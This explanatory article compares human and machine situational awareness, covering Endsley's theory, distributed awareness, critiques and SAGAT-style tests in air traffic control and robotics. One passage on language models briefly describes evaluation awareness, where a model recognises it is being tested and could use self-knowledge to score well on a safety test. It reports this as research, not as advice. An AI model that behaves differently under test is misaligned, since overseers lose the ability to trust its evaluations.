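# Can human and artificial situational awareness be compared?

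## What situational awareness means for people and for machines

Situational awareness (SA) is knowing which things in a situation matter for the task, what they mean and what they will do next. The concept comes from aviation, and researchers in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, have since applied it to driving, surgery, power stations and sport. They usually write "situation awareness". Engineers now also use the term for machines, including air traffic software, robots, cars and language models (the programs behind chatbots). Researchers disagree about whether human and machine SA are the same attribute, and whether anyone could measure both and compare the results.

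### Endsley's definition

Mica Endsley, the engineer whose definition of situational awareness (SA) most later work uses, traces the idea to military air crews of the First World War in her chapter of the conference proceedings *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (Gilson, Garland and Koonce, 1994). According to *State-of-Science*, a review of SA in individuals, teams and systems, hardly anyone used the term in writing before a few papers in the late 1980s, one of them Endsley's. IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, an overview from the engineers' professional association, links the start of the research to accident investigations in the 1980s, which identified breakdowns in pilots' awareness as a leading cause of fatal crashes.

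Nobody at Orlando thought the meaning settled. The editors conceded in their foreword that almost everyone seemed to mean something different by the term, and the consultant Lloyd Hitchcock listed definitions that ran from a pilot's knowledge of his surroundings, through a skill, to a "sixth sense". Endsley's version has three parts, which she calls levels:

- Level 1 is "perception of the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space".
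- Level 2 is comprehension of what those elements mean, in light of the operator's goals.
- Level 3 is projection: a forecast of what the elements will do in the near future.

Air traffic control illustrates the levels. Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, interviewed eight instructors at the American aviation authority's academy and listed what a controller needs to know at each level. Controllers call this knowledge "the picture". In an invented example, two airliners are flying at 35,000 feet, one heading east and one north, each at 480 knots (eight nautical miles a minute). Their routes cross 80 miles ahead of the eastbound aircraft and 84 miles ahead of the northbound one. The controller has to keep them at least five miles apart.

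At level 1 the controller reads the two aircraft's positions, headings and speeds from the radar display and sees that their altitudes match. At level 2 the controller understands that the routes cross, that both aircraft will reach the crossing at about the same time and that their altitudes will not keep them apart. At level 3 the controller forecasts when they will come too close. After *t* minutes the aircraft are 80 − 8*t* and 84 − 8*t* miles from the crossing, on paths at right angles, so the distance between them is √((80 − 8*t*)² + (84 − 8*t*)²). This distance falls below five miles just before the ten-minute mark and reaches its minimum of 2.8 miles about twenty seconds later.

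A program would do this calculation. An experienced controller would more likely recognise a pattern they have seen many times and estimate "about ten minutes" without any algebra.

The line between comprehension (level 2) and projection (level 3) is not always clear. Endsley and Rodgers put the projected separation of two aircraft at level 3, but they list an aircraft's "projected time in airspace" at level 2. This matters when scoring a person and a program level by level, because someone has to decide which level each question belongs to.

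### State, goals and action

Endsley treats situational awareness (SA) as a state of knowledge. Her chapter equates SA with a "situation model", a mental representation of the current situation, and separates it from the looking, remembering and reasoning that build it. This definition helps in comparing people with machines. An air traffic controller's eyes and brain have little in common with a radar feed and a database, but one can still ask whether both arrived at the same content, such as that two particular aircraft will cross paths in ten minutes. Some rival theories reject this definition and place awareness in the process, or in the whole system of people and equipment.

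Situational awareness also needs constant renewal. Endsley and Rodgers cite a near-collision between a DC-10 and an L-1011. The controller had noticed the possible conflict, but became absorbed in secondary tasks, stopped following it and did not mention it to the colleague who took over. One pilot avoided the collision with a last-minute manoeuvre that injured 24 people.

Endsley attributes much of what people miss to limits on attention and on working memory, the small, short-lived store that holds the information a person is currently using. A controller who has no ready pattern for a situation must use working memory to combine new data with old, forecast and choose a response, all at once. Endsley cites Fracker's hypothesis that working memory is the main bottleneck for situational awareness. On her account, experts get round this limit because long practice has left them with patterns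 in long-term memory that supply the meaning and the forecast almost immediately. Traffic software has different limits, such as data that never reached it or a rule that nobody wrote. A person and a program can therefore hold the same picture of a situation and lose it for unrelated reasons.

SA also depends on the operator's goals. The two airliners are a conflict to the controller who must separate them, but simply two arrivals to a colleague who plans the flow into an airport. Endsley writes that it would be unrealistic to expect the same elements to matter to a pilot and to the operator of an automated factory. She and Rodgers therefore derived every item on their list from a goal of the controller's job and kept the analysis as independent of particular technology as they could. Many of the items, such as altitude, heading and assigned route, could also be used to assess software. But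 the list also includes the effect of traffic on the controller's own workload and the demands of the sector relative to the controller's own capabilities. A program has either no counterpart to these or a quite different one, such as processor load.

Finally, Endsley separates SA from decision and action. Her example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew shot down a commercial airliner, killing everyone aboard. Based on reports of the incident, she argues that the crew's mistake was judging the aircraft to be hostile, not their plan for a hostile aircraft, which was to warn it off and fire if it ignored the warning. Conversely, Endsley and Rodgers note that a novice controller may understand the traffic accurately but not know what to do about it.

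Good results are therefore weak evidence of situational awareness. A device that simply turned an aircraft away from anything nearby would prevent some collisions without forecasting any. *AI Awareness* (2025), a survey of awareness in AI systems, warns that using such awareness to explain changes in behaviour risks being circular, because the same behaviour is the evidence for the awareness.

Researchers cannot directly observe the picture in a controller's head. Human SA is therefore a construct, an attribute they must infer from test results or behaviour. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) classes it with workload, trust and boredom among an operator's "hidden states". According to the survey, people understand these states well enough in ordinary terms but find them hard to define precisely or measure directly, and engineers use them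 because they help in building models of human performance. With traffic software, an engineer can open the database and read what it contains, but that does not settle whether a stored record that two aircraft are in conflict amounts to comprehension.

### Two meanings for machines

When engineers say a machine has situational awareness, they usually mean that it keeps an up-to-date model of its environment. One example is AISA, a European research project in air traffic control. According to SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic research, AISA's software collects aeronautical data and builds a knowledge graph, a store of facts linked by their relations, which describes the traffic in a sector. The graph can be used to check other software, and may show that two aircraft are not in conflict when a separate tool warns that they are, according to CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air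 traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*. The project asked whether such awareness is comparable to a controller's, the first question listed in CANSO's *Skyguide evaluating Artificial Intelligence to automate ATCO monitoring tasks*. SESAR JU has since reported that it is, and a later section examines how well the experiment supports that answer.

Cars and robots have awareness in the same sense. *AI Awareness* applies Endsley's definition to a self-driving car that monitors nearby vehicles, interprets road conditions and predicts hazards, and to a surveillance system that works out that a noise came from the wind, not an intruder. This usage is now common. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorted 2,860 studies into eleven fields, the largest of which was driving, with 600. Another field is "system autonomy", where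 the holders of SA include robots, drones and software agents, and the review states that an individual with SA may be human or machine. Fang and colleagues classified studies by topic and by whose awareness was at issue, so their review shows how researchers use the term but cannot show that a drone and a pilot have the same attribute.

With language models, the term usually refers instead to a model's knowledge of what it is and where people are using it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) takes this usage from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and defines situational awareness as the skill of working out which abstract knowledge applies to the model itself and its present context, and using that knowledge to choose actions. In an early example from the paper, a user asked GPT-3.5 for the source code at the model's own web address, and it made up code that called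 a large language model much like itself.

*Taken out of context* (2023) gives a stricter definition. A model is situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, if it can recognise which stage it is in now, and if this knowledge is self-locating. A case from philosophy illustrates the last condition: a man knows various facts about Brad Pitt but does not know that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model might know many facts about language models but never connect them with itself, and so would not use them to score well on a safety test.

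This is quite far from Endsley's account of SA. Both include knowledge of oneself, since Endsley's driver must know the speed and state of his own car. They differ more over knowledge that does not change from moment to moment. Endsley and Rodgers deliberately left fixed knowledge, such as rules and procedures, out of their analysis, whereas knowing how developers build language models is mostly fixed knowledge. Recognising the current stage is closer to Endsley's level 2, because the model has to read cues and work out what they mean. When the stage is a test, researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Even here the human comparison is odd, because a controller in a simulator normally knows that it is a simulator, and the experimenter is not trying to score whether he knows.

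The definitions also differ on action. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) includes using the knowledge as part of the skill. Under the definition in *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey, a model has SA only if it also acts on what it knows. Endsley treats knowledge and its use as separate. The 2022 paper also cautions that its term "should not be confused with notions of awareness in philosophy or psychology".

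Later papers have not always used the term "situational awareness" (SA) consistently. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* defines SA by self-knowledge but, under the same heading, lists a test built on perception, comprehension and projection alongside one that asks models about themselves. *AI Awareness*, which appeared within weeks of it, limits situational knowledge to information not tied to any single agent and treats self-awareness as a separate category. Its table of ratings for situational awareness gives "High" to adult humans, dolphins, flies, self-driving cars and chatbots, and "Low" to human infants. A fly, a car and a chatbot have no test in common, so the ratings can only be judgements about each kind of thing in its own surroundings. They may be defensible as such, but they can't be used to compare one kind with another, because "High" has no fixed meaning from one row to the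 next.

### Three questions in one

"Are they comparable?" runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- Is it the same attribute in people and machines?
- Can one test measure both?
- Does an equal score mean the same thing?

Whether people and machines can share the attribute depends largely on how SA is defined. If SA is only a correct and current representation of what matters for a task, a controller and a traffic program could both have it. If it requires human working memory or conscious experience, the program does not qualify, however well it forecasts. Under either definition, a language model's knowledge of its own circumstances seems to be a different attribute, or at best one that overlaps with Endsley's.

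An experimenter could ask an air traffic controller and a program the same questions, such as which aircraft are at 35,000 feet, which pair is in conflict, and how long until they are too close, and then check both sets of answers against the simulation. But the conditions of a test suit one kind of test taker. In SAGAT, a standard test for people, the experimenter freezes the simulation and blanks the displays before asking questions, so that the operator must answer from memory. Blanking the displays does not affect a program that reads from its database. Even if both can take the test, that alone does not show that it measures the same attribute in both.

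Equal scores can also result from different errors. Suppose the test has twenty queries, ten about the present state of the traffic and ten about its future. The controller, with the screen dark, recalls six of the present facts and gets nine forecasts right. The program gets all ten present facts but only five forecasts, because several pilots have asked for a new altitude by radio and the requests are not in its data. Both score fifteen. Anyone using that result to decide which of them could watch the sector alone would first need to know which five questions each missed.

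## Theories of who or what can be aware of a situation

If a controller and a traffic program both score fifteen out of twenty, their scores are comparable only if both can be aware of a situation in the same sense. Human factors researchers have disagreed since the early 1990s about where situational awareness (SA) is located. Some place it in the operator's mind, others place it in the operator and the equipment together, and a few doubt that the term refers to anything definite. Most of them were not considering artificial intelligence, but their answers affect what kind of SA a machine could share with a person.

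### Knowledge in one operator's mind

The best-known account is Endsley's, which defines situation awareness (SA) as a state of knowledge, separate from the processes that produce it. Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness*, a guide for practitioners, quotes this distinction but also calls SA "a continuous process", which suggests the two are easy to confuse. Endsley's 1995 article, *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, identifies attention and working memory as limits on SA, and mental models (long-term knowledge of how a kind of system works) and goal-directed behaviour as ways around those limits.

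A comparison with machines depends largely on whether these things are part of SA or only the human way of acquiring it. The article's wording favours the second reading, because something that limits how much SA an operator acquires is presumably not part of SA. On this reading, a traffic program is as aware of the conflict between the two airliners as the controller is if it holds the right facts about them, relates those facts to the five-mile rule and forecasts the conflict, even though it has no working memory.

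However, nearly all the theory's predictions come from the part about humans. In her chapter of the Orlando proceedings, edited by Gilson and colleagues, Endsley describes operators who start with the wrong mental model and keep revising it to fit new data when they should switch to another. Suppose the controller believes that the northbound airliner is about to descend. Each radar reading shows it still at 35,000 feet, and each time the controller concludes that the pilot is a little late. According to Endsley, something in the data has to show operators that the situation is different. A program with a mistaken record of the descent clearance could make the same wrong forecast. More training might help the controller, but it would not correct the program's record. So even if both have SA, research on how people lose and regain it does not automatically apply to programs.

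It is also harder to say where SA ends in a machine than in a person. In the commentary *Situation Awareness*, Wickens (2015) discusses the difference between long-term memory and working memory and relates it to how fast information changes. An air traffic controller knows the layout of the routes from long-term memory but has to keep refreshing the positions of the aircraft. A database may store both in the same way, so anyone comparing it with the controller has to decide which of its records count as awareness of the situation and which are background knowledge.

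Endsley extends her account to teams by giving each member a separate list of elements to know, based on that member's responsibilities. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness* (2024), which deals with teams of people and autonomous systems, quotes her definition of team SA. A program could have a list too, but it and the controller would then be scored on different lists, so their percentages would not be comparable. Using the controller's list for both would restore a common scale, but it would test the program on elements outside its job.

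### Consciousness directed at a task

Smith and Hancock (1995), in *Situation Awareness is Adaptive, Externally-directed Consciousness*, rejected the choice between defining SA as knowledge and defining it as a process. An earlier version of their argument, in the Orlando proceedings, draws on controllers who "lose the picture". Experienced controllers often notice that they are losing it. They could not notice this using the picture alone, so Smith and Hancock argued that SA must be whatever builds the picture and judges whether it is still good enough for the task.

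Smith and Hancock describe this as a cycle, an idea they take from the psychologist Ulric Neisser. The environment informs the operator's knowledge, that knowledge directs the operator's actions, and the actions sample or change the environment. The facts change from minute to minute, but a skilled controller's capacity to find the relevant ones and act on them stays the same. Smith and Hancock call this capacity SA.

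If "consciousness" in their title means subjective experience, nobody can compare a controller's SA with a program's until we know whether the program experiences anything. Finding out could take a long time. The 2025 survey *AI Awareness* finds no convincing test for subjective experience in AI.

But Smith and Hancock use "consciousness" more narrowly, to mean the part of an agent's knowledge-generating behaviour that the agent can control intentionally. By this definition, whether an air traffic program is conscious would depend on whether it directs its own search for information. Recording whatever the radar sends would not qualify. A program that asks a pilot to confirm an altitude because its forecast depends on the answer comes closer, although a sceptic could say that the intention is the programmer's.

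The definition also excludes some people. Smith and Hancock hold that being conscious and paying attention is not enough for SA, and that a capable operator who is not currently pursuing the task has none. They also require a "normative arbiter", an outside source of goals and standards, such as the rule that aircraft must stay five miles apart. Without one, they argue, SA would always be perfect, because whatever the operator noticed would count as the goal. A fair comparison would therefore need the same arbiter for the person and the machine. A chatbot in an open-ended conversation often has no such standard, so on this account nobody could judge how good its SA is.

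Smith and Hancock also propose a way to describe competent control without examining anyone's thoughts. Their "risk space" is a chart whose axes are factors that affect safety, such as the distance between two aircraft and their relative velocity. Thresholds divide the chart into regions, each with its own course of action: let the aircraft proceed, have the controller intervene, or have the pilots take evasive action. The two airliners in the earlier example start 116 miles apart with a relative speed of about 680 knots, and their point moves across the chart as the distance shrinks to 2.8 miles. An experimenter could mark on the chart where the controller intervenes and where the program raises an alert.

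This would compare their competence at one task, whatever the answer about consciousness. However, the published chart is only a sketch that includes two of many factors, and a crude avoidance device that forecasts nothing might match it fairly well.

Flach's *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015) helps explain how this view differs from Endsley's. In one tradition of cognitive science, researchers focus on the structures of the mind and tend to treat mind and matter as separate systems. In another, they treat mind as a means of adapting to the demands of a situation. Researchers in the first tradition would want to compare what the controller and the program represent. Those in the second would ask how well each copes with the same traffic, and would care about a difference in representation only if it affected performance.

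### Awareness spread over people and equipment

So far SA has belonged to an individual. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (2006), assign it first to the whole system of people and equipment, a theory called distributed SA. They introduce it with a fire crew. A handheld analyser detects toxic gas, and the firefighter who is carrying it pauses in a doorway. The incident commander sees the pause and orders the crew back to the vehicles, although nobody has told the commander the reading. Stanton and colleagues apply Endsley's three levels to the device as well as to the people:

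| Agent | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas analyser | Senses the level of gas | Compares it with a threshold | Indicates that long exposure could harm health |
| Firefighter | Reads the meter | Judges that the level is a personal risk | Needs to leave the building |
| Incident commander | Sees the firefighter pause | Judges that the crew is at risk | Switches to a defensive response |

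They claim only that artefacts have SA "at least in the sense that they are holders of contextually-relevant information". A thermometer would meet that condition. The table implies a stronger claim, but its last column is doubtful. Both people's entries are decisions, which Endsley keeps separate from SA, rather than forecasts of what the gas or the fire will do. The analyser's entry is closer to a forecast, but whoever set the threshold made that forecast, perhaps years before the fire. The device would give the same warning even if the gas were already clearing.

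Stanton and colleagues themselves raise another possibility, that the analyser only perceives, while the firefighter comprehends and the commander projects. If so, scoring the analyser's SA would be like scoring the SA of a controller's eyes.

They then applied the theory to the operations room of a British frigate, using land-based simulators at HMS Dryad, a naval training school. An observer sat behind an officer and listened to the radio traffic. The researchers also interviewed an expert about the decisions in each scenario. They picked out the important words in the answers, such as "threat" and "weather", and linked them in a network by relations such as "has" and "infers". The network contained 64 of these words, which they called "knowledge objects". They treated the twelve with five or more links as the core. Five of the twelve were active while the crew identified targets, and ten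 while it engaged them.

This describes what the ship as a whole needs to know, which Stanton and colleagues call the "ideal" collection of knowledge for a mission, without reference to particular jobs. They based it on observing and interviewing people. They did not report examining which objects the ship's computers represented, or in what form, so the study cannot show that the computers' share of the awareness was the same kind of thing as the crew's. Stanton and colleagues accepted that they still had to gather evidence for the theory.

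Their argument about the unit of measurement is stronger. They hold that the links between agents matter more than the agents themselves, and that each agent needs some knowledge of who knows what. For example, the controller and the program tied on fifteen points by missing different questions. If they exchange information well, and the controller knows which of them to trust on each question, together they score at least nineteen, with ten points from the program's facts about the present and nine from the controller's forecasts. If the program's display is hard to read, the pair may do no better than the controller alone. Their separate scores are fifteen in both cases, so an employer deciding whether to add the program to the control room needs the pair's score.

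In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), her response to two decades of criticism, Endsley objected that the theory confuses sources of SA, such as displays and computers, with SA itself: "Inanimate objects do not have 'awareness' of the situation or of anything else." She also saw a practical danger in treating SA as a property of the system, because it then seems sufficient as long as the necessary knowledge is somewhere in the system, even if the person who has to act does not have it.

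Salmon, Walker and Stanton took up the dispute in *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) while answering a different critic, Sidney Dekker, who had warned that talk of "lost SA" blames individuals for accidents. They recommend studying the "transactions" through which information passes between people and objects. This answers Endsley's practical worry. They imagine a trial after a patient has died in a doctor's care. A combination of drugs had caused her problems eighteen years earlier, in another state, and the doctor testifies that this information was somewhere in the system but did not get through. On their account the system had failed, because knowledge in the wrong place was not sufficient.

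Salmon, Walker and Stanton also discuss a collision at a level crossing in Kerang, Australia, where a truck hit a passenger train, killing 11 people and injuring 15. The driver had used the crossing once a week for seven years without meeting a train. He checked the warning lights but did not perceive them flashing. Prosecutors argued that he had failed to keep a proper lookout and charged him with eleven counts of culpable driving causing death and eight of negligently causing serious injury. A jury acquitted him. Salmon, Walker and Stanton point to near misses that went unreported across the system, a risk assessment that raised too little concern, a tight budget for upgrades and features of the site that hid the train. They conclude that the system, not the driver, lost situational awareness.

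Testing only the driver would have missed most of these conditions. But "loss of SA" seems too narrow a name for what went wrong, because a condition such as a tight budget is not a gap in anyone's knowledge. The failure to perceive the lights was also a fact about the driver, even if he was not to blame. One can accept that the system is the right unit for explaining the accident and still want to know what the driver perceived.

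Endsley's remaining objection, about inanimate objects, is partly a dispute over a word. Stanton and colleagues need only claim that devices hold relevant information, which Endsley doesn't deny. But she writes that an artefact could have SA if it were "a cognizant and independent decision maker", an exception that matters more for current machines than for gas analysers. Some software already makes decisions without waiting for a person, so it may count as an independent decision maker, but asking whether it is cognizant returns to the original question of what can be aware.

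### Awareness defined by function

*AI Awareness* defines awareness as a system's functional capacity to represent and reason about its own states, its capabilities and its surroundings. It distinguishes this from consciousness, which is having a subjective point of view. According to the paper, psychologists have found that people use information they are not explicitly conscious of, for example in implicit learning, where someone picks up a pattern without being able to state it. The paper also argues that observing behaviour cannot establish whether a machine has experiences. It therefore recommends setting consciousness aside and measuring awareness.

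The psychological evidence shows only that a person can be aware of an item without being conscious of it. The person is still conscious of much else, so only the definition supports the claim that something with no consciousness at all can be aware.

The review also does not fully separate the two ideas. It traces its categories partly to the psychologist Endel Tulving, who divided consciousness into three forms, and it associates basic situational awareness with the lowest of them. But it describes this lowest form as first-person experience without explicit knowledge, while its definition of awareness requires knowledge and does not mention experience.

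A more practical difficulty is that the review describes SA in two ways. In the abstract, SA is "assessing and responding to the context" in which a system operates. In the introduction, it is keeping an accurate representation of the environment and anticipating future states. The novice controller who understands the traffic but cannot act on it has good SA under the second description and poor SA under the first. The reverse may be true of a crude collision-avoidance device. Two researchers using the same review could therefore rank the controller and the device in opposite orders.

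Adopting a functional definition of SA to some extent presupposes that humans and machines can be compared. Anyone who defines SA as an accurate and current representation, wherever it occurs, has decided in advance that machines can have it. This isn't wrong in itself, since chess ratings put people and programs on one scale without any theory of how either sees the board. But the rules of chess determine who won, and there are no equivalent rules for SA. Someone has to choose which facts matter, how accurate an answer must be, and how much a forecast counts compared with a reading of the present.

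A functional definition can also exclude a system. *AI Awareness* considers a self-driving car with a subsystem that monitors its operation and reports errors. If the car cannot use that monitoring to change what it is doing, the review classes the monitoring as merely passive, which falls short of true reflection. This requirement resembles Smith and Hancock's, that SA should include checking one's own picture of the situation, but it does not appeal to consciousness, and an engineer could find out whether a particular car meets it.

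Evidence that the parts of SA are related differently in people and programs could also count against comparability. In people, missing a present fact will often spoil the forecast that depends on it, so scores for perception and projection should tend to rise and fall together. A program may have perfect access to present facts and still forecast badly because nobody gave it the right rules. If the parts are related differently, a controller's total score does not summarise the same thing as a program's, even though both fit the definition. A functional definition therefore removes one objection to the comparison, that machines are not conscious, but it does not show that the comparison will work.

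### The charge that awareness is a folk label

All of these theories assume that people have an attribute worth calling SA. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, question whether constructs of this kind explain anything. They define a folk model as an everyday idea that researchers treat as a scientific explanation, and they identify three faults in such models. Folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into specific, measurable parts, nobody can prove them false, and people easily extend them to situations they were never meant to cover.

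Their main example is complacency, the supposed tendency of operators to trust automation too much, but the argument also applies to SA. Salmon, Walker and Stanton recount a circular explanation that Dekker had criticised. An investigator says that an operator lost SA because of complacency and, when asked for evidence of the complacency, points to the lost SA.

Salmon, Walker and Stanton believe that distributed situational awareness (SA) removes the circularity, but their version is not much better. They explain that the system lost SA because SA is an emergent property, meaning one that arises from the interaction of parts. Their evidence is that SA does not reduce to what individuals think, but that would be equally true of a system that had kept its SA. The hidden train and the unreported near misses explain what happened at Kerang, and one could list them without mentioning awareness.

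Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They distinguished SA from attention, memory, workload, decision making and performance. They also argued that SA has a "ground truth", meaning that an experimenter can check an operator's beliefs against the actual state of the world or against what happens next. Wickens still strongly endorsed the construct in his 2015 commentary.

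The appeal to ground truth is a good answer to the claim that nothing about SA could be proved false. If a controller says that two aircraft will pass ten miles apart and they pass within three, the controller was wrong. Someone has to set the standard, as Hitchcock pointed out at Orlando. Even altitude can mean height above the ground or above sea level, and comparing an operator's picture with the experimenter's assumes that the experimenter chose correctly. A comparison between a person and a program could easily show a false difference if the program reported one altitude and the controller the other, but careful experimenters can solve this problem.

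However, checking individual answers does not show that they all reflect one attribute. Perhaps remembering altitudes, spotting conflicts and forecasting separations are different abilities, and SA is just a convenient name for them. Even many studies would not rule this out, because researchers who accept the three levels will naturally collect and sort their data by them.

SA is also only loosely linked to performance. In her Orlando chapter, Endsley reports a study in which SA was related to performance only among participants with the skill to use it. The same study found that poor SA need not lead to poor performance if people realise they lack it and act more cautiously. Both findings are plausible, but a researcher could use them after the fact to excuse almost any result. To make the theory testable, the researcher would have to measure skill and caution separately and predict beforehand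 whose performance should depend on SA.

Dekker and Hollnagel would prefer that researchers focus less on uncertain states of mind and more on the characteristics of performance. For a controller and a program, this might mean comparing how many conflicts each one detects, how early, and with how many false alarms. This comparison requires no theory of awareness, and it may be enough for someone choosing equipment. But it would not distinguish a program that forecasts conflicts from one that happens to react well in the trial traffic, a difference that could matter a great deal in unfamiliar traffic.

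If the strong form of the charge is correct, the question of whether machine SA matches human SA has no answer, because there is no single human attribute for the machine to match. The reply by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens seems to refute the claim that SA is untestable but does not settle whether SA is one thing or several. If it is several, researchers can still compare people and machines on each of them. For example, an air traffic controller may be better at anticipating what pilots will request and a program better at keeping track of altitudes, but there would be no fact about which is more aware overall.

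## Tests designed for human operators and what they assume

*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) reports that military buyers commonly require a new system to maintain or improve its operators' situational awareness (SA). Testers therefore have to measure SA even though theorists disagree about what it is. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) sorts the measurement techniques into six families: questions asked while the task is paused, questions asked while it runs, self-ratings, ratings by an observer, measures of performance, and records of the operator's processes, such as eye movements. The designers had human operators in mind, and each technique relies on some fact about people that may not be true of a machine, for example that they forget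 what they can no longer see.

### SAGAT step by step

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the late 1980s, starts with a goal-directed task analysis before any simulator session. The tester identifies the goals of the operator's job, the decisions each goal requires, and what the operator needs to know at each level of situational awareness to make those decisions. Endsley and Rodgers did this for air traffic controllers. Green and colleagues warn that the analysis takes a lot of time, but without it the tester has no good reason to ask one question rather than another.

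Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) did such an analysis in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* for people who use a tablet to help 20 simulated robots find a target. The robots can search on their own, but hazards they cannot detect will disable them. The analysis produced six groups of facts the operator needs, including where the working robots are, which cells of the map are dangerous and whether any robots are trapped. The researchers then wrote queries to cover these facts.

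For the controller with two airliners on crossing routes, the queries might be:

- Level 1: What is the northbound aircraft's altitude?
- Level 2: Which aircraft is on a route that crosses the northbound aircraft's route at the same altitude?
- Level 3: If nobody changes course, speed or altitude, which two aircraft will be less than five miles apart within the next fifteen minutes?

The controller then works the simulated traffic as usual. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the controller cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks a selection of the queries. The controller answers from memory, and the simulation resumes. The experimenter later checks the answers against the simulator's record at the time of the freeze. The score is the percentage correct, often with a separate figure for each level. Endsley found no effect on performance from pauses of up to five minutes,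 although interruptions might be expected to disrupt the task.

Level 3 answers are harder to mark because the record at the freeze doesn't show what happens next. A good controller would also turn one of the airliners after the freeze, preventing the conflict they had correctly forecast. Testers avoid this problem by making the query conditional, as in the example above.

Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, used conditional queries of this kind outside a simulator. Thirty people worked with a robot dog in a room arranged like a disaster site. Half followed the robot through augmented reality glasses, which draw graphics over the real scene, and half on a phone. Three times, the researchers stopped the robot, whited out the participant's headset (the phone group wore one too) and asked six questions, three about the robot and three about the surroundings.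 The first stop came just after a remote-control car drove out from behind a table. Participants had to say which way the car was moving, whether it was heading for their path, and whether it would cross ahead of them or behind. At the same stop, 13 of 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was relative to them, compared with 7 of 15 with phones. The groups did not differ reliably on questions about the surroundings.

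Several of these questions have only two possible answers, so a participant who had noticed nothing, or a program that guessed, would still get about half of them right.

If an experimenter gives the air traffic version to software that logs every radar reading, blanking the screen leaves the log intact. The software will answer level 1 queries correctly whenever the radar feed is correct, so its level 1 score measures the feed and the record-keeping. The experimenter could block access to the log, but the software would then fail for a reason that has no human parallel, and how badly it failed would depend on which records the experimenter withheld. A language model raises a similar problem because it works from the text supplied to it. The experimenter has to decide whether to keep or delete the earlier traffic reports, and that decision largely determines the score. Blanking makes more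 sense for a program built to imitate human memory. Gonzalez, Saner and colleagues describe giving SAGAT to such a program in *Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in Individuals and Teams*.

Traffic software that has no language also cannot read the queries, so an engineer must translate each one into a database search. For the level 2 query above, the engineer would search for equal altitudes and intersecting routes. But the query was supposed to test whether the software could work out that these are what matter, and the engineer has already done that for it. A fairer procedure would accept only conclusions that the software had reached and stored before the freeze.

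### The covered and uncovered display

Nguyen and colleagues report a long-standing objection that freeze techniques, even when used on people, may test memory instead of SA. Controllers at work can look at the screen again. In one analysis of aviation errors, forgetting accounted for only about 9% of SA errors, so a test that relies heavily on recall could penalise people for lapses that seldom cause problems on the job.

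Gonzalez and Wimisberg (2007), in *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Decision Making*, tested how much the blanking matters. Their 36 participants ran a simulated water purification plant, a network of 23 tanks with two pumps each. They had to move water through chains of tanks before a series of deadlines. No more than five pumps could run at once, and a stopped pump needed ten simulated minutes of cleaning before it could run again. Everyone played 18 rounds, six a day for three days.

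The simulation stopped twice in each round, at random moments, for two minutes each time, and the player answered as many queries as possible from a set of 18. Eight queries were about perception ("Click on the pumps that are cleaning"), five were about comprehension (such as which chain held the most water), and five were about projection (such as how many gallons the player would miss in the whole round). During the queries, the display went blank for 17 players, as in standard SAGAT, and stayed visible for the other 19.

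| Queries | Correct with display covered | Correct with display in view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | 42% | 75% |
| Comprehension | 33% | 43% |
| Projection | 44% | 46% |
| All | 39% | 57% |

Covering the display lowered players' perception scores by 33 percentage points but barely changed their projection scores. That is plausible, since the screen shows which pumps are running but not how much water the player will eventually miss. More surprisingly, players got a quarter of the perception queries wrong even with the answers on the screen. Having the information visible was clearly not enough to answer correctly, since players had two minutes for the whole set and some queries required them to find every tank that met a condition.

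Scores rose over the 18 rounds only in the covered group, and only for perception and comprehension. Gonzalez and Wimisberg had expected practice to help more when the display stayed in view. They suggest that players who could see the screen had no reason to draw on what they had learned about the plant. The covered group may instead have improved because players learned what to memorise for the test, since the schedule of arriving water was identical in every round and the queries came from the same set of 18. Gonzalez and Wimisberg note that the queries may have drawn players' attention to important parts of the task.

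They also measured working memory with a test in which a person sees a series of rotated letters, decides whether each is a mirror image, and afterwards recalls which way each one pointed. Scores on this test predicted SA scores in the covered group (a standardised coefficient of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect relationship) but not in the uncovered group (0.22, which could easily be chance). This is the main evidence that blanking the screen turns SAGAT partly into a memory test.

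However, a significant coefficient in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not show that the groups differ. Gonzalez and Wimisberg tested the difference directly and did not find one, though they point out that the variables in that analysis overlapped too much for it to be informative. With one predictor, a standardised coefficient is a correlation, so the groups can also be compared using the usual test for correlations from separate groups. With groups of 17 and 19, this gives a p-value of about 0.13. The difference is probably real, given how directly the covered condition depends on recall, but 36 people were too few to establish it.

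Uncovering the screen doesn't remove memory from SA altogether, either. *Individual differences in working memory affect situation awareness*, a master's thesis with 99 participants, found that working memory predicted level 3 scores, but not level 1 scores, on a measure that did not depend on recall. This makes sense if people need working memory to predict how a situation will develop. Experience seems to reduce the need. In the water plant, the correlation between working memory and SA fell as players practised, and *Memory Processes of Flight Situation Awareness* (Sohn and Doane, 2004) found that spatial working memory was most predictive of SA among novice pilots.

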